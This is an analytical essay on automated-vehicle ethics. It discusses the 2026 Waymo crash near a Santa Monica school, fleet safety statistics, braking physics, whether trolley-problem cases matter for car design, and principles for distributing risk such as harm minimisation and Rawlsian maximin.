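A robot can search for a way out of a dilemma by thinking through more plans or by acting to learn more about the situation. Kasenberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with a military drone that has found a man about to kill twelve people. Its weapon would also hit four civilians standing near him. A program that can only fire or hold fire faces a dilemma, but the drone might be able to draw the man away from the civilians or attack later from another angle. It may have to try luring him away to find out whether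 that works, and a failed attempt could make matters worse. How long the drone can search depends on when the man will attack.

Kasenberg and colleagues want a robot to keep the least bad plan it has found and stop searching while it still has time to act on it. If that plan takes two seconds to carry out and the deadline is ten seconds away, the search can last at most eight seconds. They are more cautious about physical exploration, though they think a robot should try harmless measures, such as shouting and waving at the workers on the track.

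Their paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiment. They expect that no algorithm will solve every solvable case in time. For a drone that can circle for several minutes, a longer search could well find a solution. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco had less than a second, and in a case like that the most useful search takes place earlier, while the car is still deciding how fast to approach.

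### The crash in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The crash is a test of whether good design keeps a car from reacting too late, though it involved no choice between victims because only one person was in danger.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gives this account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was empty. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the crash site. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

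Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front end, near the right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Unlike the Cruise taxi, the car stopped almost immediately and moved to the kerb only after a remote worker had called the emergency services and given it directions.

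The NTSB gives no impact speed. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. However, The Robot Report noted that the comparison with a human driver was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

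If Waymo's figures are right, the car detected the girl too late to avoid hitting her by braking fully. Unless it could have steered around her, it was probably already in an inevitable collision state. A moment earlier she was still hidden behind the SUV, so a planner that accounts only for people its sensors detect would have registered no danger.

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects to Waymo's comparison with a modelled human driver because the model covers only how the driver reacts once the danger is visible, not whether the driver should have slowed down beforehand. The modelled driver never looks away from the danger, but Koopman thinks a careful and competent driver would also expect a child to appear between vehicles during school drop-off and would drive accordingly. He also considers it misleading to call a crash unavoidable merely because the car could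 no longer stop when it detected the child.

### How much slower would have been slow enough?

A simple calculation suggests that the car could have avoided hitting the girl by going slightly slower. Under constant deceleration, a given braking distance removes the same amount from the square of the speed, whatever the starting speed. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph removes 17² − 6² = 253. A car starting at the square root of 253, or about 16 mph, would have stopped just before reaching her. The table applies the same calculation to other speeds.

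| Speed when braking begins | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| 15 mph | 0 (the car stops short) |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 20 mph | about 12 mph |
| 25 mph, the speed limit | about 19 mph |

The modelled human brakes later, removes only 17² − 14² = 93, and would have had to be driving at under 10 mph to stop in time. So Waymo has a point about reaction speed, since the computer could drive considerably faster than a person and still avoid the child. Koopman's objection also holds, because the car was going a little too fast to stop in time, even with its quicker reactions.

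The calculation is only a rough guide, as it uses rounded figures from the company and ignores several facts:

- A slower car covers less ground before its brakes take effect, which leaves it a longer braking distance. The real limit may therefore have been slightly above 16 mph, and impacts from 20 or 25 mph would have been harder than the table shows.
- Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so deceleration is not constant.
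- The girl was moving. She came from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path. A car arriving a few tenths of a second later might have missed her without stopping.
- A different speed or position in the lane would have changed the moment when the sensors could first see her.

Even so, a car doing 15 mph, the speed limit until 40 feet earlier, would very probably have avoided her. Driving a tenth of a mile at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than three seconds.

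Neither federal investigation has settled how cautious the car should have been. By September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause and still described its account as preliminary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation five days after the crash. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA said it would investigate whether the car had used "appropriate caution" near the school and how Waymo intends its cars to behave there. According to the notice, the girl was behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. In November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned the NHTSA investigation but reported no outcome.

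### Errors, failures and hidden hazards

A designer could fix the weakness Koopman describes by having the software assume that a child might run out of any gap between vehicles. Other causes of forced choices are harder to remove. Gerdes thinks that if a car always takes the care it legally owes others, only a few causes remain: another road user's failure to take care, a mechanical fault, a tree falling onto the road, or a sinkhole.

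Other people's errors can cause a collision with a self-driving car that has done nothing wrong. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports on such a collision in Los Angeles in July. According to Waymo, a car hit a pedestrian who was pushing a cart across the street, swerved into the opposite lane and struck the Waymo. A self-driving car can't keep a safe distance from every oncoming vehicle the way it can from the vehicle ahead.

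Mechanical failure removes options that the planner relied on. If a vehicle's brakes fail, it cannot use an emergency stop as its escape manoeuvre. A second braking system makes total brake failure much less likely, but not impossible. The operator of an unmanned aircraft can prepare for a loss of power by choosing routes that always keep empty ground within reach, but over a large city there may be none.

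Robots can avoid some hazards by not operating in dangerous conditions. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with a Californian regulator, excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. Waymo's cars tend to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier. If a car meets conditions outside its limits during a trip, it should be able to reach a minimal risk condition. But it has to detect those conditions first, and it may detect a patch of ice only when its wheels slip.

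Gerdes's list of remaining causes also depends on the car working as intended, which real cars don't always do. In *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, Miller (2026) describes a Waymo recall after several cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. Waymo also recalled its cars in December 2025 because they could pass school buses with their red lights flashing. According to The Straits Times, most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the corrected software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

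The people supporting the car can make mistakes too. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus had active signals. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the worker answered no, although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, but consulting a human had led a safely stopped car to make a dangerous move.

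### Small risks over many miles

These events may all be rare on any one trip, but a fleet makes many trips. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, with the most miles in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares them with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. It publishes the number and percentage of crashes avoided, which readers can use to estimate how many still happened.

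| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Crashes that still happened (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | about 78 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 86 | 6 or 7 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 3 |

The figures for all injury crashes come from Waymo's own summary, and those for pedestrians come from Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. If they are accurate, prevention works very well, especially for pedestrians.

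Waymo calculated the human benchmark itself and, according to Clubic, raised the number of human injury crashes by 32% because drivers don't report every minor crash. The data cover city streets, often with nobody in the robotaxi, and there are still too few to analyze fatal crashes separately. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the average human's car may be old and lack automatic emergency braking, so the comparison partly reflects differences in equipment.

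An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supports the general picture. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

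The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. These made up 22% of the 736 they reviewed, because companies must also report very slight contacts. Because of the same rule, the 797 crashes in six months that Infobae reports from Waymo's federal record don't contradict the safety figures.

These statistics don't measure how often a car had to choose whom to harm, and none of the crashes in Santa Monica, San Francisco and Los Angeles is a documented case of such a choice. Outside observers would find such a case difficult to recognise, because crash counts don't include the manoeuvres that the software evaluated and rejected.

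Even rare choices add up over enough miles. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a car has to choose which people to harm once in a billion miles. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or nearly 4 million a week, so at that pace its fleet would face one such choice roughly every five years. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. If automated cars drove all of those miles, they would face about 3,000 such choices a year at the same rate. Halving the rate would still leave 1,500.

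### Speed already distributes risk

If a slightly slower car would have missed the girl in Santa Monica, a designer could go further and make every car drive slowly enough to stop for anyone who might appear. The required speed depends on how close a hidden person could be. Suppose a car responds in 0.2 seconds and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Distance at which a person may appear | Highest speed that still allows a stop |
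|---|---|
| 5 metres | about 16 mph |
| 2 metres | about 9 mph |
| 1 metre | about 6 mph |

A car that passes close to a line of parked vehicles would have to drive very slowly. A five-mile trip takes 12 minutes at 25 mph and 50 minutes at 6 mph. Drivers stuck behind might overtake in dangerous places, and ambulances would take longer to arrive. Cars that stop whenever they are unsure cause similar problems. During a power cut in December 2025, many Waymos blocked streets in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

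Extreme caution could cause more injuries overall. Passengers who find robotaxis too slow may drive themselves instead, and human drivers had about three times as many crashes per mile in the insurance institute's study. Their driving would increase the danger to people nowhere near the slow robotaxi.

Because of these drawbacks, no manufacturer can choose a speed that removes all risk without disadvantaging someone. But they don't justify driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school, where a child is quite likely to appear and slowing down delays the passenger by only a few seconds. Driving at 25 mph rather than 15 saves a passenger about ten seconds over a tenth of a mile. If a child runs out as the girl in Santa Monica did, the calculation above shows that the higher speed turns a near miss into an impact at 19 mph. The passenger saves time, but most of the danger falls on a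 child whom nobody can identify in advance.

A car's position in its lane has the same effect. Koopman discusses a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, that hit the opening door of a parked car in January 2026 and may have slightly injured the driver's hand. He suggests that a careful human might have slowed down or moved left in the lane. Moving left gives the person opening the door more room but leaves less for an oncoming cyclist.

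## If such dilemmas are rare, does the trolley problem still matter?

Good design makes forced choices rare. Many of the decisions that still shift risk from one person to another are about speed and road position, and they involve no identified victim. Several philosophers and engineers conclude that trolley cases have little to offer designers of automated vehicles. Their most popular argument is the easiest to answer.

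### Too slow to need a choice, too fast to make one

Keeling calls it the Not Going to Happen Argument:

1. Trolley cases are relevant to dilemmas in which a vehicle must harm someone and choose whom.
2. Automated vehicles will not encounter such dilemmas.
3. Therefore, trolley cases are irrelevant to the values that should guide an automated vehicle.

The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* supports the second premise by listing what a real case would require. A driver must notice the coming collision in time to consider alternatives, have only one other path, which also ends in a fatal collision, and still be able to steer into it. The article calls this combination "vanishingly unlikely" and says such crashes never appear in the news or in court. But news reports and court records, like crash counts, seldom include the options a driver or computer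 rejected, and even very rare cases add up across a large fleet.

Keeling summarises a better argument for the second premise, from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. If a car is going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision, it can normally just stop, so a dilemma is unlikely. If it is going too fast to stop, it probably lacks the control it would need to decide who gets hurt.

Whether he is right depends on the speed. Suppose a car can brake by 8 metres per second every second, and it uses half of its tyres' grip to move 2 metres sideways. The sideways movement takes one second at any speed, but the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

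| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move 2 metres sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres per second (22 mph) | about 6 metres | 10 metres |
| 16 metres per second (36 mph) | 16 metres | 16 metres |
| 30 metres per second (67 mph) | about 56 metres | 30 metres |

The argument works at 22 mph, because a car that is too close to stop is also too close to make this swerve. At 67 mph, a car that is 40 metres from an obstacle can't stop but can still steer round it. It has nearly nine-tenths of a second in which steering would work and braking would not, and the Cruise taxi in San Francisco needed only about half a second to respond to the woman in its lane. The real interval is shorter, since a car needs time to build up the sideways force and to straighten out afterwards. Still, at high speeds there seems to be a period when a car can no longer stop but can choose where to go.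 Fast roads have few pedestrians, so the choice would mostly be between vehicles.

### Why braking in a straight line is usually best

At lower speeds, a car that can't stop in time can avoid what's ahead only by swerving sharply. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) considers a properly maintained car that will hit something whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves while braking, where neither obstacle is another vehicle on the road. She argues that the car should always brake in a straight line, so it never has to choose a victim.

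Her reason is the physics of tyres. Braking and steering draw on the same limited grip. In a standard simplified model, the shares of grip obey this rule:

(share used for braking)² + (share used for steering)² ≤ 1

A car that uses 60% of its grip for steering therefore has at most √(1 − 0.6²), or 80%, left for braking. Suppose it is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) towards a person standing 10 metres ahead. With the same tyres as before, it needs 14 metres to stop.

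| Grip used for steering | Grip left for braking | Speed after 10 metres | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 18 mph | 0 |
| 60% | 80% | 22 mph | about 1.6 metres |
| 80% | 60% | 25 mph | about 1.8 metres |
| 100% | 0% | 34 mph | about 1.8 metres |

If the car uses 60% of its grip to steer, it moves far enough to miss a person in the middle of its path. But it then reaches whoever is standing beside that person at 22 mph instead of 18, with almost 50% more energy.

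Davnall worries more about the car losing control than about it losing braking. A car that swerves sharply may skid, and when a collision is unavoidable, a skidding car is much more dangerous than one making a controlled stop. Justifying the swerve would also require far more detailed information about the surroundings than she expects the car's sensors to provide. She quotes a Google engineer, Andrew Chatham, who said in 2016 that the answer is almost always "slam on the brakes". Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also wants braking to be the default. He adds that a car leaving the road may roll over or encounter people it had not detected. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral student.

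The argument is convincing when the car has little information about where people are, but weaker when it has reliably detected five people ahead and one to the side. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the five has a 5% chance of dying if the car hits them at 18 mph, and that the one person has a 10% chance at 22 mph. Braking straight would then cause 0.25 expected deaths, and swerving would cause 0.1. Braking straight is still better if the risk of a skid adds more than 0.15 expected deaths to swerving, but the grip formula isn't enough to establish that it does.

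Braking may also fail to remove the danger. In an example from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for a car with five passengers. Braking won't stop the truck, so the car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will hit an elderly pedestrian. Davnall limits her solution to single-vehicle cases for this kind of reason. She also sets aside brake failure, which she considers rare and usually predictable in a car that monitors its own brakes.

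Her solution doesn't extend to unmanned aircraft or rescue robots, either, because stopping may be impossible for them or may help nobody.

### Learning from cases that never happen

Keeling is willing to suppose that automated vehicles will never meet a trolley case. He replies that the conclusion still doesn't follow, because it needs a further premise: that a type of case is relevant only if vehicles will encounter it. He thinks this premise is false, and compares trolley cases with the ideal gas law from physics:

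*PV* = *nRT*

The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* to the amount of gas *n*, with *R* a constant. It describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law predicts the behaviour of many real gases well because it isolates how one property affects another.

Trolley cases can isolate moral properties in a similar way. As an example, Keeling takes a claim by the psychologist Julian de Freitas and two colleagues that the main safety goal for any driver, human or machine, is to avoid harm. They thought that considering trolley dilemmas was very unlikely to improve automated vehicles. Keeling agrees that it won't make a car better at avoiding harm, but says that this objection is like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. Trolley cases can instead test whether harm is the only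 thing that matters. If it were, Thomson's surgeon would be obliged to kill one patient to save five, just as the tram driver would be obliged to turn. Most people reject the conclusion about the surgeon, so they must think that something besides the amount of harm matters.

The comparison with physics is helpful but too favourable to the trolley problem. A physicist can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law, but nobody can measure how far the right action in a messy crash departs from the right action in a tidy example. Judgments about the tidy example also rest on intuitions, which could be mistaken. Keeling replies that the critics should give a reason to believe that a property such as killing, as opposed to letting die, works in a radically different way on real roads. The critics' best candidate for such a reason is risk.

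### Can answers about certainty guide choices about risk?

Nyholm and Smids think that real crashes differ from trolley cases in kind. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. In a trolley case, the agent knows what each action will cause, and nobody asks who created the danger.
2. In a real crash, the outcomes are only more or less probable, and some of the people involved may be at fault.
3. Reasoning about risk and fault differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes.
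4. Therefore, answers to trolley cases reveal little about real crashes.

They have a strong case for the second premise. Most car accidents kill nobody, as Davnall notes, and a small change in the angle or speed of an impact can greatly change a pedestrian's injuries. Nyholm and Smids also point out that a person facing a trolley has to decide on the spot, for which the law makes some allowance. A car's designers, they note, can discuss the question for as long as they need.

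The objection about fault is easier to answer. A pedestrian may have crossed against a red light, and a manufacturer may owe its passengers special protection. Keeling accepts that trolley cases usually leave out such facts and so can't provide the whole answer. But if it matters whether a car kills someone or lets him die, it still matters when fault is also relevant. A philosopher can also add fault to a trolley case, for example by saying that the one person on the side track caused the brakes to fail.

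On risk, Keeling's reply is that trolley cases help to establish what makes an outcome bad, while a separate procedure deals with probability. He uses the standard formula for expected utility. For an action *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ (car's confidence that the world is in state *w*) × (utility of doing *a* in *w*)

For each action, the car should consider every state the world might be in, such as one where a pedestrian steps into the road and one where she doesn't. It should multiply the utility of the outcome in each state by its confidence in that state, add the results, and take the action with the highest total. Probability affects the total only through that confidence. Trolley cases bear on the utilities, which the car needs whether or not it is certain what state the world is in.

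His example of the skidding motorcyclist can show how the parts work together. Suppose the car estimates a 70% chance that, if it brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into three pedestrians and kill them. If it accelerates into him, he has a 90% chance of dying, and the pedestrians are safe. These probabilities and the two sets of utilities in the table are invented.

| How the designer values a death | Braking | Accelerating | Car's choice |
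|---|---|---|---|
| Every death counts −1 | 0.7 × 3 × −1 = −2.1 | 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 | Accelerate |
| Letting someone die counts −1, killing counts −3 | 0.7 × 3 × −1 = −2.1 | 0.9 × −3 = −2.7 | Brake |

The probabilities are the same in both rows. The car's choice changes because the designer has taken a position on whether killing is worse than letting die, which is the subject of the trolley problem. Better sensors would make the probabilities more accurate, but the designer would still have to decide which row to use.

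Davnall doesn't believe that risk and outcomes can be separated like this. She borrows an example from Barbara Fried about a city considering a new sports stadium. Building it carries a small risk that a worker will die. The city has to decide how much to spend on safety to meet its obligations to the workers, which is a moral question about risk from the start. If it first asked how to value the certain outcomes, it would instead be asking how many hours of sport are worth a life, which isn't the decision it faces.

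The objection has some force against the formula. If nothing else differs, imposing a 1% risk of death on each of 100 people and killing one person for certain both result in one expected death. Many people would still judge them differently, perhaps because each of the 100 could reasonably accept a small risk. A designer could assign a value to putting someone at risk, but a trolley case with certain outcomes can't show what that value should be. Such a case can help settle how much worse killing is than letting die, but not how large a risk one person may impose on another.

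Hölzer makes a related complaint about a 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who defend trolley cases as a "laboratory of the mind" that keeps realistic detail from obscuring the moral issue. Hölzer does not object to this as philosophy, but he points out that the book also advises lawmakers, who need the details it leaves out. Lawmakers must know how much moral weight a probability carries before the crash and how to compare injuries of different severity.

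### The dilemmas of everyday driving

Even if trolley cases are informative, they may draw attention away from more important questions. Himmelreich argues that the really hard questions arise in ordinary situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing or turning across traffic, and that we should study these instead of extreme situations, which are a distraction. Roff (2018), writing for the Brookings Institution, likewise argues that many other design choices in the mathematics by which autonomous cars learn are far more important morally.

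Two studies from Delft University of Technology examine one ordinary case. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles. They showed the specialists a video in which a car taking its passenger to an important meeting catches up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid the car to cross into the opposite lane. That lane is empty for now, but the car can't detect a safe place to pass.

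Only one specialist, an expert on the law, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should overtake despite the lines, partly to save the passenger time, but also because they thought a car close behind could make the cyclist anxious and holding up traffic could create new dangers. Across the interviews, safety came first, and obeying the rules was important only as long as it didn't conflict too badly with other aims. The sample was small and the interviewers mainly asked what the car would do, so the study is better evidence of which reasons experts consider than of how many hold each view.

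Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, simulated a similar situation. Their software scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1, separately for a policymaker, the cyclist and the driver. The driver's score stays at 1 for the first ten seconds the car is close behind the cyclist, then falls towards 0. If any score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new plan.

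Without this software, the simulated car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With it, the car replanned after 11.5 seconds, crossed into the other lane and arrived after 18. The driver's score recovered, but during the overtaking the policymaker's score fell because the car had crossed the line, and the cyclist's fell because the car was close. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their system detects a conflict of values without resolving it. But the people who set the thresholds had already decided a good deal by allowing the driver ten seconds of patience and the cyclist five, and by letting the planner lower its penalty for using the forbidden lane once someone's patience ran out.

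Such decisions matter because cars make them so often. Suppose that passing slightly too close raises the chance of hitting a cyclist from one in ten million to two in ten million. A fleet that overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year would then hit ten more of them each year, even though no single journey would look like a dilemma.

Himmelreich is therefore right about priorities, at least for cars. But the questions that trolley cases raise also arise in everyday driving. A car that passes close to a cyclist to save its passenger ten seconds may put the cyclist in the same danger as one that does so to avoid an oncoming motorcycle. Most people would probably excuse only the second manoeuvre. Foot and Thomson compared cases that differ in a single respect, and their method is just as useful for deciding how closely a car may pass a cyclist.

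### A moral question or a political one?

Himmelreich has another reason for thinking that trolley cases address the wrong question. People disagree about moral principles, so an answer derived from one person's principles is unlikely to be widely accepted, and he thinks a successful answer must be. Trolley cases are about what an individual should do, whereas a society has to find a compromise that its members can accept. The World Economic Forum article is more pessimistic, concluding that regulators can do little with the trolley problem because philosophers have reached no consensus on it.

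Keeling agrees that broad acceptance is necessary but denies that it is enough. If a majority voted for cars to follow an immoral principle, there would still be a moral reason to reject the result. He also denies that people reject laws that rest on moral arguments, since the strongest arguments for punishing theft and murder are partly moral and nearly everyone accepts those laws.

This last comparison is weak. People accept laws against murder because they already agree that murder is wrong, but Himmelreich is concerned with how to proceed when people disagree. Keeling's point about compromise is better, because people who negotiate a rule for cars need reasons to offer one another, and a principle that survives many test cases is a better reason than a mere preference. Still, no principle can settle who has the authority to choose it for everyone else, and trolley cases don't help answer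 that question.

### Puzzles without an answer key

Much of the dispute comes from using the same dilemmas for two purposes, which the philosopher Travis LaCroix distinguishes. A dilemma can probe a principle by showing that it has a consequence people find hard to accept or that it overlooks a distinction. Engineers can also use a dilemma as a benchmark, a standard test on which a system earns a score, but LaCroix considers this a misuse.

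A benchmark needs correct answers. A program that identifies animals in photographs can be scored because somebody knows which photographs show cats. Nobody has established a correct answer of this kind for a trolley case, and philosophers value the hard cases because the answer is in dispute. If a car's program gives the expected response in 90% of trolley cases, the score measures its agreement with whoever supplied the answers, not how ethical it is. A manufacturer or regulator could mistakenly treat a high score as proof that the car is safe to release. LaCroix allows that benchmarks would make sense if philosophers had determined which moral theory is correct, but they have not.

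Keeling defends trolley cases but identifies a similar problem. Some philosophers have used the cases as inputs to a crash program, which receives a list of victims and returns a permitted action. He concedes that this use invites the objections about rarity, missing facts and unrealistic knowledge. Separately, learned systems may be unable to follow such instructions.

Much of the critics' argument therefore stands. Designers should put most of their effort into ordinary driving, and a car that can't avoid a collision should normally brake in its lane. But that default also determines who is put at risk, since the danger stays with whoever is in front. The rule is easy to defend when the car can barely tell what is around it. If sensors improve enough for a car to reliably detect five people ahead and one to the side, its designer will need a reason for having it brake straight towards the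 five. The physics of tyres may no longer provide one, and the designer would have to ask, as Foot did, whether it is worse to steer into one person than to keep going towards several.

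## By what principle could a robot choose whom to put at risk?

A designer can choose among several principles to justify steering one way or the other, but they conflict even when all the risks are known. In an invented case that makes them easier to compare, a car carrying one passenger cannot stop in time, and its software has estimated each person's chance of dying under three options.

| Option | Each of two pedestrians | Passenger | Cyclist | Expected deaths | Highest individual risk |
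|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight ahead | 40% | 1% | 0 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Steer into a wall | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Steer into the next lane | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0.60 | 60% |

The cyclist is riding in the next lane and has nothing to do with the emergency. Expected deaths are the sum of the individual risks, so braking gives 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.81.

### Minimising expected deaths

A car that minimises expected deaths hits the wall. This principle is attractive because it counts everyone's life equally, inside or outside the car. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) report that the transport researcher Noah Goodall proposed that automated vehicles should minimise overall harm in dilemmas, but they reject the idea.

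Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller defend harm minimisation by appealing to self-interest. Bracanović explains in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that they think owners who could choose their own car's setting would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose cars can only hit the wall or change lanes, and each person is the passenger in half of these emergencies and the cyclist in the other half. An owner's average risk of dying in an emergency is then as follows.

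| | Other people's cars hit the wall | Other people's cars change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's car hits the wall | 25% | 55% |
| Owner's car changes lanes | 0 | 30% |

A car that changes lanes lowers its owner's risk by 25 percentage points, whatever other people choose. But if every owner chooses that setting, everyone's risk is 30% when it could have been 25%. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require all cars to minimise harm.

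The car's choice depends heavily on its estimates. If the software underestimates the passenger's risk by six percentage points and overestimates the cyclist's by the same amount, the true totals are 0.56 for the wall and 0.54 for the next lane, so changing lanes would have been better. The mistake adds only 0.02 expected deaths, but it determines whether the passenger or the cyclist is in danger. Real errors could be much larger. D'Amato and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no system could accurately predict the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead.

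Accurate estimates would create a different problem, because using them would punish people for being careful. The philosopher Patrick Lin pointed out that a car that must hit one of two cyclists would aim for the one wearing a helmet, since that cyclist is more likely to survive. A defender can reply that the car should follow whichever policy minimises deaths in the long run, which would mean ignoring helmets if aiming at them discouraged people from wearing them.

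The American political philosopher John Rawls raised a deeper objection, that adding up gains and losses in this way disregards the distinction between persons. The pedestrians' survival does not compensate a dead passenger. Bracanović adds that a car programmed to sacrifice some people for a larger number uses those it sacrifices merely as means. He compares this to the survival lottery, John Harris's thought experiment in which a computer picks a healthy person at random and doctors kill that person to give the organs to two or more patients.

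The comparison with the doctors doesn't fit the wall case very well. If the passenger seat were empty, hitting the wall would still save the pedestrians, whereas the doctors need their victim's organs. So the passenger is not a means of saving anyone, although that doesn't show that killing her is permissible.

Bracanović also argues that people would live in fear of a car selecting them because they happened to be outnumbered. He considers the reply that such cars would make everyone safer on average, but says people would reject the survival lottery even if it did the same. He admits he has not settled how people would actually feel. He proposes giving cars no rule for choosing between lives, and accepts that more people would die as a result. In the worked case, such a car would presumably brake, which is the option with the most expected deaths.

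Another complaint is that the passenger never agreed to be sacrificed. Lin discusses this complaint in *Autonomes Fahren* (Maurer, Gerdes, Lenz and Winner, 2015), using the example of a car that must either drive off a cliff, killing its only occupant, or collide with a school bus. If the two vehicles hold 30 people and each has a one-in-three chance of dying, the collision would cause 10 expected deaths, so the car should drive off the cliff. If the other vehicle is a car with one occupant and the risk to each person is the same, the collision would cause only 0.67 expected deaths, so the car should stay on the road.

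Lin accepts that a human driver facing the bus might choose to drive off the cliff. But he thinks it is different for a machine to make that choice without her consent, or without her knowing that it could. He suggests that manufacturers discuss this possibility with the public in advance, which would help the buyer but perhaps not a child in the back seat.

### Protecting whoever is in most danger

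In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben proposes an alternative based on Rawls's own theory. The car would estimate each person's chance of survival under each action, then take the action that a self-interested person would accept from Rawls's "original position", an imaginary fair negotiation in which nobody knows which of the affected people they will turn out to be.

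Leben adopts Rawls's assumption that people in that position would use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. In the worked example, the lowest chance of survival is 60% if the car brakes, 50% if it hits the wall and 40% if it changes lanes, so the car brakes. If the worst-off people under two options are equally badly off, the car can compare the second worst-off, and so on.

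Leben extends the approach to search and rescue drones in *Ethics for Robots*, where he argues that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms. He wants engineers to work on that problem directly instead of imitating human moral psychology. Maximin seems suited to the problem because the person who fares worst under it can't name another option that would have left everyone safer than she is.

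But people in the original position might not choose maximin. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) consider a car that can go straight, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car following maximin swerves. Someone equally likely to be any of the four people would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car goes straight and a 45% chance if it swerves, so she would want it to go straight.

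The same reasoning undermines maximin in the worked case. A person equally likely to be the passenger, the cyclist or either pedestrian has about a 20% chance of dying if the car brakes, 12.5% if it hits the wall and 15% if it changes lanes. She would choose the wall, and so would a car that minimises expected deaths.

Rawls answered that people in the original position don't know how likely they are to occupy each place, so they can't calculate such averages. This is plausible when they are choosing a society's basic institutions for a whole lifetime, but less plausible for a car whose software already has a count of the people involved and estimates the probability that each will die. Leben would need a reason for using those probabilities while ignoring the chance of being each person. In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Keeling also argues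 against the proposal.

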